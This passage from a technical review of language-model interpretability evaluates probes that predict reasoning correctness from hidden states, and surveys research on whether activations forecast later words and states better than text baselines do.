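The other settings should be chosen with the same care. Kirin used cross-validation, grouped by question and run only on the training and validation questions, to choose the number of PCA components and the strength of the classifier's penalty on large weights.

### The first result, and two rival explanations

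The first set had 599 new questions. After the exclusions, 412 held-out answers from 165 questions remained, and 45 of those answers were wrong. The baseline was token confidence, meaning the average and the lowest log probability of the 48 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing, while the probe's was 0.758. Kirin reports a gain of 0.243 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365.

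The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples questions. Kirin draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, takes all the answers to each, and recomputes the gain. Kirin repeats this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual answers instead would treat four similar answers as four independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. Kirin scores both predictors on the same resampled questions, so an unusually easy set affects both alike.

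One rival explanation was that the probe only picked up information available in the visible text. A TF-IDF classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens had an AUROC of 0.641, which is 0.118 below the probe's. After the results were known, Kirin also trained two text readers, with their settings fixed before the first fit. DeBERTa-v3-large, an older language model designed for classification, scored 0.770, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.552.

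However, the DeBERTa score is sensitive to how the answers are labelled. It fell to 0.523 when the labels came from the first answer in the text instead of the last, while the probe scored 0.777. That rule left only 29 wrong answers, one fewer than the minimum Kirin had set, so these scores are not a good basis for ranking the two methods.

#### Difficulty as a confound

The other possible explanation was question difficulty. Deep proofs fail more often, and a probe can detect from the prompt that a question is deep. This makes difficulty a confound, something that influences the outcome and that a probe can detect, so the probe can succeed without finding what the researcher was looking for. Token confidence over the first 48 tokens evidently contains little information about difficulty, so a probe that outperforms it may still be relying on difficulty.

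Kirin checked this after seeing the first result. Proof depth and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.686. With both added to token confidence in the baseline, the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

### Keep the baseline from being swamped

For that check, Kirin had to repair the combined predictor, which receives both the baseline features and the activations. The original version had put them all through PCA together. After scaling, every number has the same variance, so the four baseline features among 24,580 numbers account for 0.016% of the total variance. PCA keeps the combinations with the most variation, and those consist almost entirely of activations. On the first 170 questions of the older test, the baseline features received 0.011% of the weight.

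The combined predictor was therefore just the hidden-state probe. On the first set, both had an AUROC of 0.758, and the reported gain of 0.243 is the probe's score minus the baseline's. Conditional probing is meant to measure what the activations add to the baseline features, and a predictor that discards those features can't do that. Kirin's remedy was to compress only the hidden states and then attach the baseline features unchanged.

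Li and colleagues solve the problem with stacking, which trains predictors in two stages. Their task is to detect errors in answers to cybersecurity questions. They first train a separate classifier on each of five blocks of information, such as the prompt and the text of the answer, and a sixth on the hidden states. A second classifier then combines the six scores, so the hidden states contribute only one number, however many dimensions they have. They train this second classifier on scores for examples that the first-stage classifiers had not trained on. Otherwise, a first-stage classifier that had memorised its training examples would look far more reliable than it is.

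They also check that the combined baseline's AUROC is no more than 0.02 below that of any single block. This check would have helped in the physics study by Mishra and colleagues, where the nine combined features scored lower than entropy alone. When a baseline scores lower than one of its parts, some of the apparent gain from activations may come only from making up for that weakness.

The strength of the baseline also limits how much activations can add. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.944. The baseline alone had 0.989, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.991, a gain of 0.0016. On a multiple-choice task, the hidden states alone had only 0.829, but they added 0.029 to a baseline of 0.820. Ranking the two results by the hidden states' own scores would put the first ahead, even though the hidden states added more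 in the second.

### A second set with difficulty in the baseline

Kirin then repeated the difficulty test on 1,164 new questions, all with a proof depth of 3 or 4, and committed to the analysis before generating any data. The baseline combined token confidence with six properties of each question: prompt length, proof depth, the number of variables, the number of facts, the number of rules, and which option was correct.

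Kirin included the last of these, the correct option, because the hidden states contain it, even though nobody would know it when making a real forecast. On 155 wrong answers from the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice 17.4% of the time. If the model makes more errors when the correct option is, say, "unknown", a correctness probe could use the identity of that option to predict errors without detecting anything about how a particular answer is going.

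The probe appears to pick up a property of the question rather than of the particular attempt. Kirin also tested the probe on pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options. It matched each answer's own option in only 54% of cases, which is compatible with chance. The earlier finding therefore doesn't show that the model represents the right answer internally while it writes the wrong one.

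| Test | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, with question features added | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Second set, with the end-of-prompt hidden state also added | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

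With only token confidence in the baseline, the second set gives a clear gain, as the first did. Adding the question features cuts that gain to about a third of its size, though part of the drop may come from the repaired predictor, which Kirin introduced at the same step. The baseline and the hidden states now score about the same separately, at 0.681 and 0.683, but reach 0.734 together, so they don't contain quite the same information.

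The baseline in the last row includes the model's own hidden state at the end of the prompt, so it is no longer based on the input alone. The remaining gain of 0.049 suggests that the first 48 tokens of reasoning add information that the probe could not get from that state.

Only 59 of the 735 held-out answers were wrong, which limits the precision of all these figures. If the answers were independent, a standard formula would put the margin of error for a single AUROC near 0.7 at about ±0.08. The margin for the gain is somewhat smaller because both predictors are scored on the same answers. A better design would include more questions that the model gets wrong, since adding more correct answers would improve precision very little.

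### Compare two answers to the same question

Question features can only control for the kinds of difficulty the researcher thought to measure. Kazei tested one category of question at a time, such as obscure questions, which holds difficulty roughly constant. The within-question comparison holds it exactly constant. It takes one correct and one wrong answer to the same question and checks whether the probe scores the correct one higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

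In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, a predictor that uses only whether a question is hard has an AUROC of 0.738 across all answers. Within a question, it gives both answers the same score, so every pair is a tie and the result is exactly 0.5.

On Kirin's second set, 43 held-out questions had both correct and wrong answers. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong answer to the same question gave 73 pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of them, with an interval from 64% to 83%, compared with 52% for the baseline of token confidence and question features. Only token confidence could help the baseline separate the two answers, because the question features are the same for both. Kirin had planned this test, and it shows that the probe detects more than question difficulty.

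Later checks with more data gave similar results. To use every question, Kirin trained several probes, each on all but one share of the questions, and scored each answer with a probe that hadn't been trained on its question. The probes were right on 71% of all 237 pairs. The same procedure on the first set gave 68% over 209 pairs.

#### A text reader does as well

The within-question result is not evidence that the activations predict better than the text. On the 73 held-out pairs, a TF-IDF classifier given the same 48 tokens was right 75% of the time, and DeBERTa 72%. Over all 237 pairs, TF-IDF was right 76% of the time and the probe 71%. Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but the result could still be explained by the wording of the two answers, which differs from the start because of sampling.

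Kirin's timing check, which also came after the results, suggests why word counts are enough. In 185 of the 237 pairs (78%), the final choice appears earlier in the wrong answer than in the correct one. The probe was right 76% of the time on those pairs. On the other 52, it was right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The choice nearly always comes after the 48 tokens, so the probe isn't detecting it. More likely, the opening of an answer already shows whether the model will give a quick conclusion or a long derivation, and on these questions quick conclusions are more often wrong. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. If so, the probe may have found a sign of how long the answer will take rather than an internal estimate of whether the reasoning is sound. An observer could find the same sign in the answer's wording.

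### Repeat the test elsewhere

Kirin tried the procedure on GSM8K and on a second checkpoint (a version of the model from another stage of training), but neither test was conclusive.

The first attempt on GSM8K, with 600 problems, left only 21 wrong answers in the held-out data. Kirin had set a minimum of 30, so a second attempt used 2,000 problems and a cut at 96 tokens. In that attempt, adding the hidden states to token confidence and the problem's features raised the score by 0.059 (interval −0.039 to 0.156). Within questions, the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). The timing of the final choice barely separates correct from wrong answers on GSM8K (53%, compared with 78% on the logic questions), so a probe that mainly detects signs of timing would be expected to do badly here.

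The second checkpoint is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which was trained further to produce Ouro-RLTT. It received the same 1,164 logic questions but gave a final answer in only 47% of its attempts, which left 74 questions with both correct and wrong answers. The rule for choosing the cut gave 32 tokens. Kirin read 20 of the texts at that length, and in most of them the model was still adding invented options to the list in the prompt and had not begun to reason. The probe was right in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval from 46% to 67%, and added 0.021 across questions.

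These intervals all include both no effect and a useful effect, so Kirin calls the results unresolved rather than negative. The positive within-question result is therefore limited to one family of logic questions and one checkpoint.

### Settle the analysis in advance

A researcher who has seen the results can usually find a choice of cut, label or baseline that makes them look better, often without meaning to. Writing down the analysis before seeing the results prevents this and lets readers tell planned tests from later exploration. Kirin's paper makes this distinction for most of its checks.

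| Check | Settled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First set, gain over token confidence | Before the results | 0.243 |
| First set, difficulty in the baseline | After | 0.073, unresolved |
| First set, fine-tuned text readers | After, with settings fixed before fitting | AUROC of 0.770 and 0.552 |
| Second set, question features in the baseline | Before | 0.053, unresolved |
| Second set, 73 held-out pairs | Before | 74% |
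| Second set, all 237 pairs | After | 71% |
| Second set, pairs separated by timing | After | 76% and 52% |
| GSM8K, 2,000 problems, across questions | Before | 0.059, unresolved |
| GSM8K, 253 pairs | After | 53%, unresolved |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 102 pairs | Before | 57%, unresolved |

The later checks have some value. The one on difficulty led to the second set, which tested it properly. But much of the interpretation depends on the timing result, which nobody has yet repeated with a plan fixed in advance.

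Even a fixed plan can leave some choices unspecified. Kirin's code did not specify how to assign questions to cross-validation folds when several had the same number of answers, so the assignment depended on how a particular computer broke ties. Kirin tried 31 random orders. The gain of 0.053 varied only between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in 16 orders and included it in the other 15. A result this close to the significance threshold shouldn't be called significant or insignificant based on one run. The within-question figure was much steadier, at 73% or 74% in every order.

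The plan should also state how large a gain would matter. Subhnil and colleagues decided beforehand that a probe had to beat the strongest predictor that didn't use hidden states by at least 0.05 in AUROC, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. For predicting correctness, their probe scored 0.81 on both models, and a classifier using eleven features of the written solution scored 0.78 on one and 0.77 on the other. Both intervals excluded zero, but the differences were below 0.05, so they recorded that the probe had failed to meet the margin. With 144,000 solutions per model, the interval can exclude zero even when the difference is trivial, and without the margin this result would have looked like a success.

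### A checklist

- State the target exactly, including how the label handles several answers, unreadable answers and the token limit.
- Put the cut before any stated answer, choose it without the labels, and read a sample of the cut texts.
- Give the baseline every token that the model had processed by the cut, and include measures of difficulty.
- Keep all answers to one question, and all near-copies of it, on the same side of every split.
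- Choose layers and settings on the training data only.
- Confirm that the combined predictor actually uses the baseline features and that the baseline isn't weaker than its best part.
- Report the scores for the baseline, the activations and both together, with an interval for the gain that resamples questions.
- Compare correct and wrong answers to the same question, and run a text reader on the same pairs.
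- Fix the analysis, the random seeds, the minimum number of errors and the smallest gain that matters before seeing the labels, and mark every later check as such.

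## How well do hidden states predict later hidden states and later words?

A model's hidden states predict many of its later hidden states and words well, but most researchers have compared them with weak text baselines or none.

### Later layers at the same token

The logit lens decodes a provisional output from a middle layer (such as "jazz" in the Miles Davis example), but it fails in most layers of some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a prompt for which the logit lens gives no interpretable prediction before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers.

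The tuned lens, which that paper introduces, passes the hidden state through an affine map before decoding it. Each layer has its own map, trained to make the decoded output match the model's final output. On the same prompt, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at earlier layers, and its perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) was substantially lower in general. Both lenses decode the same hidden states, so the tuned lens did better only because its maps made more of the information in them usable.

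High accuracy near the last layer is no surprise. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the last hidden state is the one after layer $l$ plus whatever the remaining layers contribute:

$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(A_i^{k} + F_i^{k}\right)$$

In GPT-J-6B, a lens on layer 27 lacks only the last layer's two contributions, and a lens on layer 28 lacks nothing, so accuracy at layer 28 must be 100% whatever the text. Pal and colleagues cite a related result by Din and colleagues, who used linear maps to predict a later layer's hidden state from an earlier layer's and preserved about 95% of the outputs of two older models, GPT-2 and BERT.

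Success at a middle layer is more informative, but the target is still the model's next word, and every other language model also learns to predict the next word from text. If a small model that reads "Miles Davis plays the" also predicts "trumpet", the hidden state gave no advantage over the text. Comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens can't show whether the hidden state has such an advantage, because both lenses use activations.

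### Extrapolating through the layers

Jaca and colleagues call a hidden state's path through the layers a vertical trajectory. They note that every layer has its own weights, so the rule for getting from one state to the next changes at each step, unlike the pendulum's. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one can extrapolate such paths anyway.

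Researchers cut Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens and ran them through a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. The paths these states followed through the layers ran close together. When the researchers kept only the 256 directions with the most variation at each layer, the model's output probabilities changed little. They diverged from the original probabilities by about 10% as much as the outputs for unrelated inputs diverge from each other.

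To predict the hidden state after layer $m$ from the one after layer $l$, they used

$$\tilde{h}^{m} = U_m\,\Sigma_m\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,U_l^{\top}\,h^{l}$$

The columns of $U_l$ are the main directions in which the hidden states vary after layer $l$, and $\Sigma_l$ gives the amount of variation along each. The formula expresses the hidden state in terms of these directions, rescales each component to match the variation typical of layer $m$, and rotates the result into layer $m$'s directions.

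Sarfati and colleagues found close agreement between the predicted and true positions "at the ensemble level", and a linear classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the formula takes $U_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ from the true hidden states at layer $m$, so on those same texts the predicted points have the correct spread in every direction by construction. Similarly, if you rescaled a class's maths marks to have the same spread as its history marks, the two sets would look alike even if no pupil's maths mark predicted their history mark.

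The errors for individual passages were roughly Gaussian with a mean of zero, and their variance for each coordinate was about $0.64\,e^{0.18m}$. This variance grows by about 20% per layer, or nearly ninefold from layer 12 to layer 24. Hidden states also grow with depth, so we can't tell from this what share of the variation the formula predicts.

The fitted variance depends only on the target layer $m$, not on how far back the prediction starts. Taken literally, this means predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is no more accurate than predicting it from layer 12, which would be odd in a residual stream, where layer 20 only adds to layer 19's result. The likely reason is that the formula matches the overall shape of the two clouds of hidden states, not individual pairs. A linear map fitted to the pairs by least squares, which is closer to how the tuned lens works, would have a smaller squared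 error on the data used to fit it.

Sarfati and colleagues point out that the true paths are deterministic. They extrapolate from one token's position and ignore the other tokens, which attention also reads, so their model includes a random term to stand for what those tokens would contribute.

Training seems to shape these paths. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), a score that is lower for straighter paths averages 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in the same kinds of model before training. But Sarfati and colleagues saw straight, almost parallel paths in an untrained GPT-2. The papers disagree about untrained networks, perhaps because they measure straightness differently. Neither result compares activations with text.

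### Later words from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues used four methods to test how much a single hidden state reveals about words beyond the next one. They took positions from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J-6B. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next word is "New", so the first word of interest is "York".

The first is a linear map from the hidden state at "in" directly to a score for every vocabulary entry. The second is the linear map described earlier, which estimates a later hidden state and decodes it into a word. The researchers trained separate maps for each layer and each distance on 100,000 positions, which had 518 tokens of context on average.

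The third method transplants the hidden state into another prompt. The researchers run GPT-J-6B on a generic text such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". At a chosen layer, they replace the hidden state at the text's last token with the hidden state from "in", and let the model continue. Nothing in the generic text suggests New York, so if the model produces "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried that information.

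A generic prompt may extract the information poorly, so the fourth method learns the prompt. It replaces the prompt's token embeddings with ten trainable vectors. For each layer, the researchers train these vectors on 10,000 positions to make the model's output after the transplant match its output in the original context as closely as possible, while keeping GPT-J-6B's weights fixed.

The learned prompt worked best at layer 14, halfway through the network. The table gives each method's accuracy at that layer in predicting the word after next, on 1,000 test positions. The last column weights the other two by how common short and long tokens are in the test data.

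| Method | Last context token under 4 characters | 4 characters or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 24.9% | 24.4% | 24.7% |
| Transplant into a generic prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% | 49.1% |
| Bigram model | | | 20.1% |

The paper's headline result comes from the learned prompt, which reaches more than 48% accuracy at the best layers, compared with 20.1% for the bigram model. At layer 14, the linear maps beat the bigram model by only about five points, and the generic prompt ties with it.

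#### What the learned prompt adds

The methods also get different inputs. To test the transplants on "York", Pal and colleagues feed the word "New" into the new run after the transplanted state. To test them on the word after "York", they feed in "New York". The linear maps get only the hidden state at "in". The learned prompt's 49% therefore doesn't come from one hidden state alone, and part of its lead over the linear maps may come from the extra word.

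The bigram model is a reasonable check on how much that extra word helps, assuming it also starts from "New". Its 20.1% suggests how well that word predicts the target without any other context, so the transplanted state probably adds a good deal. For targets further ahead, the check would need a model that uses two or three preceding words, because the transplanted run receives more of the true text.

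The learned prompt also has a much more powerful reader, because after a transplant at layer 14, half of GPT-J-6B can still process the hidden state. This may help explain why accuracy peaks in the middle. An early hidden state contains little information from the context, and a transplant near the end leaves few layers to process it. Pal and colleagues take the peak as a sign that the middle layers encode information about later words, which could also be true. For the immediate next word, accuracy peaks at the last layer, as it must.

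#### Easy test items

Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J-6B had correctly predicted the next token of the real text. This leaves out many passages where the model was uncertain or wrong, so the accuracy on ordinary text would probably be lower.

The learned prompt was right 26% of the time when GPT-J-6B's confidence in its next-token prediction was below 30%, and 95% of the time when that confidence was above 90%. Words that the model predicts with high confidence are often easy for other text predictors too. But the result did not depend on long names such as "New York City". Within multi-token names, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% for the first, second and third words after the next one, similar to or slightly below the overall figures.

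#### A matched text baseline

A bigram model predicts from one word, while the hidden state it is compared with can draw on more than 500 tokens of context. Outperforming the bigram model shows that the state contains information about the wider context, but not that the state predicts better than the context itself.

A matched baseline for the linear maps would be a text reader that gets the same context, up to and including "in", and predicts GPT-J-6B's word after next without seeing "New". Any language model can do this by summing over the possible next words $v$:

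$$p(x_{T+2} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_v p(v \mid \text{text})\; p(x_{T+2} \mid \text{text}, v)$$

If the reader gives "New" a probability of 0.9, and "York" a probability of 0.95 after "New", then the overall probability of "York" is at least 0.855. A researcher could also fine-tune the reader to predict the word directly, on the same 100,000 positions, with GPT-J-6B's outputs as labels.

For the learned prompt, the text reader should also get the word "New". Its task is then ordinary next-word prediction, which even small language models do far better than bigram models. A second useful control would keep the learned prompt and the word "New" but transplant a hidden state from an unrelated passage. The drop in accuracy would measure how much the right hidden state contributes.

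One of the paper's examples shows why the comparison with a text reader matters. At the end of "Marty McFly from", the hidden state at layer 25 decodes to "Back to the Future". The prompt names the film's main character, so a text reader with some knowledge of films could make the same prediction. Pal and colleagues mention recurrent networks and other architectures as possible further baselines. Their experiments show that GPT-J-6B's hidden states contain readable information about later words, but not whether a text reader of similar size would predict those words better.

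### The content of the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whole paragraphs rather than single words. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write a million texts, which contained about ten million paragraphs, and used the activations at each paragraph break to predict the paragraph that followed.

One method transplants those activations, from every layer, into a prompt that contains only a start marker and a paragraph break. The model then generates up to 128 tokens. The other method uses a linear map from the activations to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate network called SONAR turns into text. The researchers scored each predicted paragraph by comparing its embedding with that of the real one. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

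| How the paragraph was produced | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| The model, with a blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 |
| The model, with only the real paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| The model, with the whole preceding text | 0.82 |
| The real paragraph, encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations are about as informative as five tokens of the upcoming text. This is a helpful unit, but those tokens are not an input-text baseline, because they come from the upcoming text and leave out the preceding text.

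The model itself is the only predictor that is given the preceding text, and it scores much higher than the others. The researchers treat its score of 0.82 as a ceiling. It is also the text predictor used in the proof of the data-processing inequality, where the predictor contains a full copy of the model. It scores below 1 partly because sampling can produce a different paragraph each time.

Ratings of the outputs by a language model show that the linear map mainly recovers the topic. The linear map's output was at least in a related field for 76% of paragraphs, compared with 43% for the transplant and 99% for the model with the full text. Only 3% of the linear map's outputs and 15% of the transplant's matched the real paragraph in moderately specific details, compared with 79% for the model with the full text.

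The topic is also the easiest thing to predict from the text alone. The writing prompts named the kind of document, its title and a list of topics to cover. A fair baseline would embed the prompt and the paragraphs already written, then train a linear map from that embedding to the same SONAR vector on the same examples. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether the activations reveal more about the next paragraph than the document's title and previous paragraphs do.

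#### When the next topic becomes readable

A smaller test used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to write two paragraphs on different topics. The researchers transplanted activations from tokens around the paragraph break and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 for activations from before the break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it.

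In a related experiment, the prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about another topic, such as monster trucks. In Gemma, the transplants recovered little of the second topic until the paragraph break. If Gemma's prompts also named both topics, the text specified the second topic from the start, and the model could still access it by attending to the prompt. The text would then be a better predictor than the activations at the latest token, which would count against the summary claim for a single position.

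Forecasts for a whole document were weaker. A linear map predicted an outline of the coming text from the activations at the end of the prompt. The outline matched the text's subject at least loosely in 61% of cases, but captured even minimal details in only 24%. The prompt's title and list of topics would be a hard baseline to beat here too.

### Comparing compressed activations

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) base the main results of *Internal Planning in Language Models* on the mutual information between compressed versions of earlier and later activations. They use this measure instead of probes because a large probe may learn relationships that the model itself doesn't use.

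The researchers train one network to assign each block of earlier hidden states to one of 256 codes, and another to assign each later hidden state to one of 64. Each network learns to reconstruct its own input activations from the codes, without access to the other network's input. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information from these counts. Because the later states have only 64 codes, the mutual information can be at most 6 bits, so the researchers compare results within an experiment and don't interpret their absolute size.

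The first task used sequences from an artificial grammar. The earlier codes had the most information about the hidden state that determines the next token. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of that level.

In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' second task, the model had to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and every path runs from point 1 to point 2. In a simplified example, 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 are both correct. Here the earlier codes contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. They suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

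The input text may offer a simpler explanation. By design, only two points in these puzzles connect directly to the goal, while at least four connect to the start. Anyone who looks for the number 2 in the list of connections can therefore narrow the second intermediate point down to two candidates without finding a path. To test whether the activations contain more than that, one could compress the prompt's tokens with the same kind of network and measure the mutual information between the resulting codes and the later hidden states.

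The codes also lose much of the information in the activations. On the shorter puzzles, a block of earlier hidden states had about 591,000 numbers on average, and the reconstruction error was 75% of the block's magnitude. Two codes could therefore be weakly related even if the activations they represent are strongly related.

#### Inconclusive probes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried the more direct test on the grammar task. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the last layer's hidden state at a later token from all the hidden states in the prefix. The error was nearly the same however far ahead that token was. A second set of probes, which predicted the later tokens themselves, clearly beat random guessing only for the next token. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

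They attribute the failure to the large number of values in both the input and the target. The result is also hard to interpret because they divide each error by the largest error in the same setting, so nearly equal scores could mean that every probe did well or that every probe did badly. Comparing the errors with those from always predicting the average hidden state would have distinguished these cases. Comparing them with a text reader's errors would have tested whether activations were better predictors than text.

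### Predictability as a measure of computation

*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) proposes measuring how much useful work a model is doing by how poorly its earlier internal states predict its later ones. Next-token loss is a poor guide to this, because random text has a high loss even though it contains no pattern to find.

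They insert a new layer, which they call PHi (for "prediction of hidden states"), into the middle of a network. An encoder $q$ compresses the hidden state $h_t$ into a smaller description $z_t$, from which the upper layers must continue. A second component, the prior $p$, tries to predict $z_t$ from the earlier descriptions alone. The PHi loss is the divergence between the two distributions:

$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})\big)$$

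The loss is zero when the prior predicts exactly what the encoder produces. Training also penalises this loss, which discourages the encoder from keeping details that don't help to predict later tokens. The encoder has seen the current token but the prior has not, so *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) describes the loss as the useful new information in that token that the earlier descriptions could not predict.

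Herrmann and colleagues trained small networks on four kinds of sequence. Two only required the network to recall memorised material, one was random, and one required it to work out an unfamiliar artificial language from examples. Only the last kind had a high PHi loss. Across 1,000 new languages, more complex languages tended to have higher PHi loss, with a correlation of 0.37 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.43) after controlling for next-token loss.

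They then added the layer to a pretrained Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters. On written solutions to maths problems, the correlation between PHi loss and difficulty was statistically clear but very small, at 0.079. When the model had written both correct and wrong solutions to the same GSM8K question, the solution with the higher PHi loss was more likely to be correct, even after they controlled for next-token loss. But choosing the solution with the lower next-token loss, a simple output-level signal, was already right 71% of the time. Both measures can be computed only after the solution is finished, so neither can predict in advance whether it will be correct.

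A known flaw in the measure is that copying raises the PHi loss even though copying isn't complex. If a random sequence appears twice, the model has to carry the first copy through the new layer to predict the second.

Controlling for next-token loss shows that the PHi loss measures something different from next-token loss, but it doesn't test whether earlier internal states predict $z_t$ better than the text does. This design would make that easy to test by training a second prior of the same size, which takes the earlier tokens as input instead of the earlier descriptions, and comparing how well the two predict $z_t$. If the second prior did as well, the earlier internal states would offer no advantage over the text for predicting the next one.

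### The missing text reader

This report looks most closely at five studies, by Sarfati, Pal, Pochinkov, Ustaomeroglu, Herrmann and their colleagues. None of them compares how well hidden states and a strong model that reads the text predict later activations, so they can't show that hidden states predict later hidden states better than the text does. Other researchers may have run such a test.

A fair comparison is harder to design for predicting later hidden states than for predicting later words. Because of the residual stream, a hidden state and the later state it predicts use much the same coordinates, so a linear probe already has roughly the right form to map one to the other. A text reader first has to learn how the other model arranges the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. To reduce this disadvantage, a researcher could train a linear map from the reader's own hidden states to the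 target, using the same examples as the probe.

The probe and the text reader should also either both see the tokens in between, such as "New", or both do without them.

A simple forecast from past activations could also serve as a minimum standard for the trained probe. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) makes such a forecast by fitting a straight line through the hidden states at the previous three, five or seven words and extending it by one step. The paper uses the distance between this forecast and the real hidden state to study how people process language.

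The score should not depend on the scale of the target. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that one common version of usable information quadruples if the target's values double, even though the target contains the same information. Reporting the share of variation that each predictor explains avoids this problem. The same precautions apply to predicting more distant hidden states, such as the one at the end of a chain of thought. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) tries to predict that state for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters without going through the steps in between.

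## Is the information stored for later use or left over from the current prediction?

A probe can predict a later word from a hidden state even if the model never uses that state to produce the word. Suppose a probe can predict "York" from the hidden state at "in" in "Madison Square Garden is located in New York". When the model reaches "New", it might retrieve the city from that hidden state, or it might attend to "Madison Square Garden" again and work out the city afresh. The probe would score equally well in both cases. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need to prepare them in advance to continue the series.

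If the model does use the hidden state later, the information may be there for either of two reasons. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls them pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for predicting the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes features that help predict the next token, and the same features happen to help at later positions. For example, a model that works out that an arena is in New York in order to predict "New" has information that also helps it predict "York".

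A probe can't tell whether information is stored for later use or left over from the current prediction, because the hidden state contains it either way. The two explanations differ in why the network learned to compute the information, so Wu and colleagues changed the training process.

### Training a model to ignore the future

Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The loss at one position affects the computation at that position and at all earlier ones, because attention reads the earlier hidden states. Writing $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, the full gradient is

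$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \Big[\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Big]$$

The first term improves the prediction at position $i$. The second trains the model to compute information at position $i$ that helps later predictions, which is the source of pre-caching. Myopic training removes the second term. The model can still learn to attend to earlier hidden states and use them at later positions, but it isn't trained to make those states more useful for later predictions.

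The myopia gap is how much worse the best myopic model performs than the best ordinary one. A large gap means good predictions require pre-caching, while a small one means breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

#### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task. At each step $n$, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. The correct output is $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is much easier to compute one sine at each step, store it, and add up the last ten when the switch comes on.

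The ordinary networks learned to do this. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the first layer's hidden state at step $n$, although the current output doesn't need it. The probe couldn't have computed the sine from $x_n$, since the two have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary networks' errors were between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic networks' were between 0.97 and 1.26, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary network computed the sines even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of them never contribute to a later output.

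#### Natural language

The gap was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model's loss was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context.

A small gap shows that a model could do well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it. To check this, another network was trained only to predict the next token, using the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so pre-caching for later positions raised the ordinary model's next-token loss by only about 0.02.

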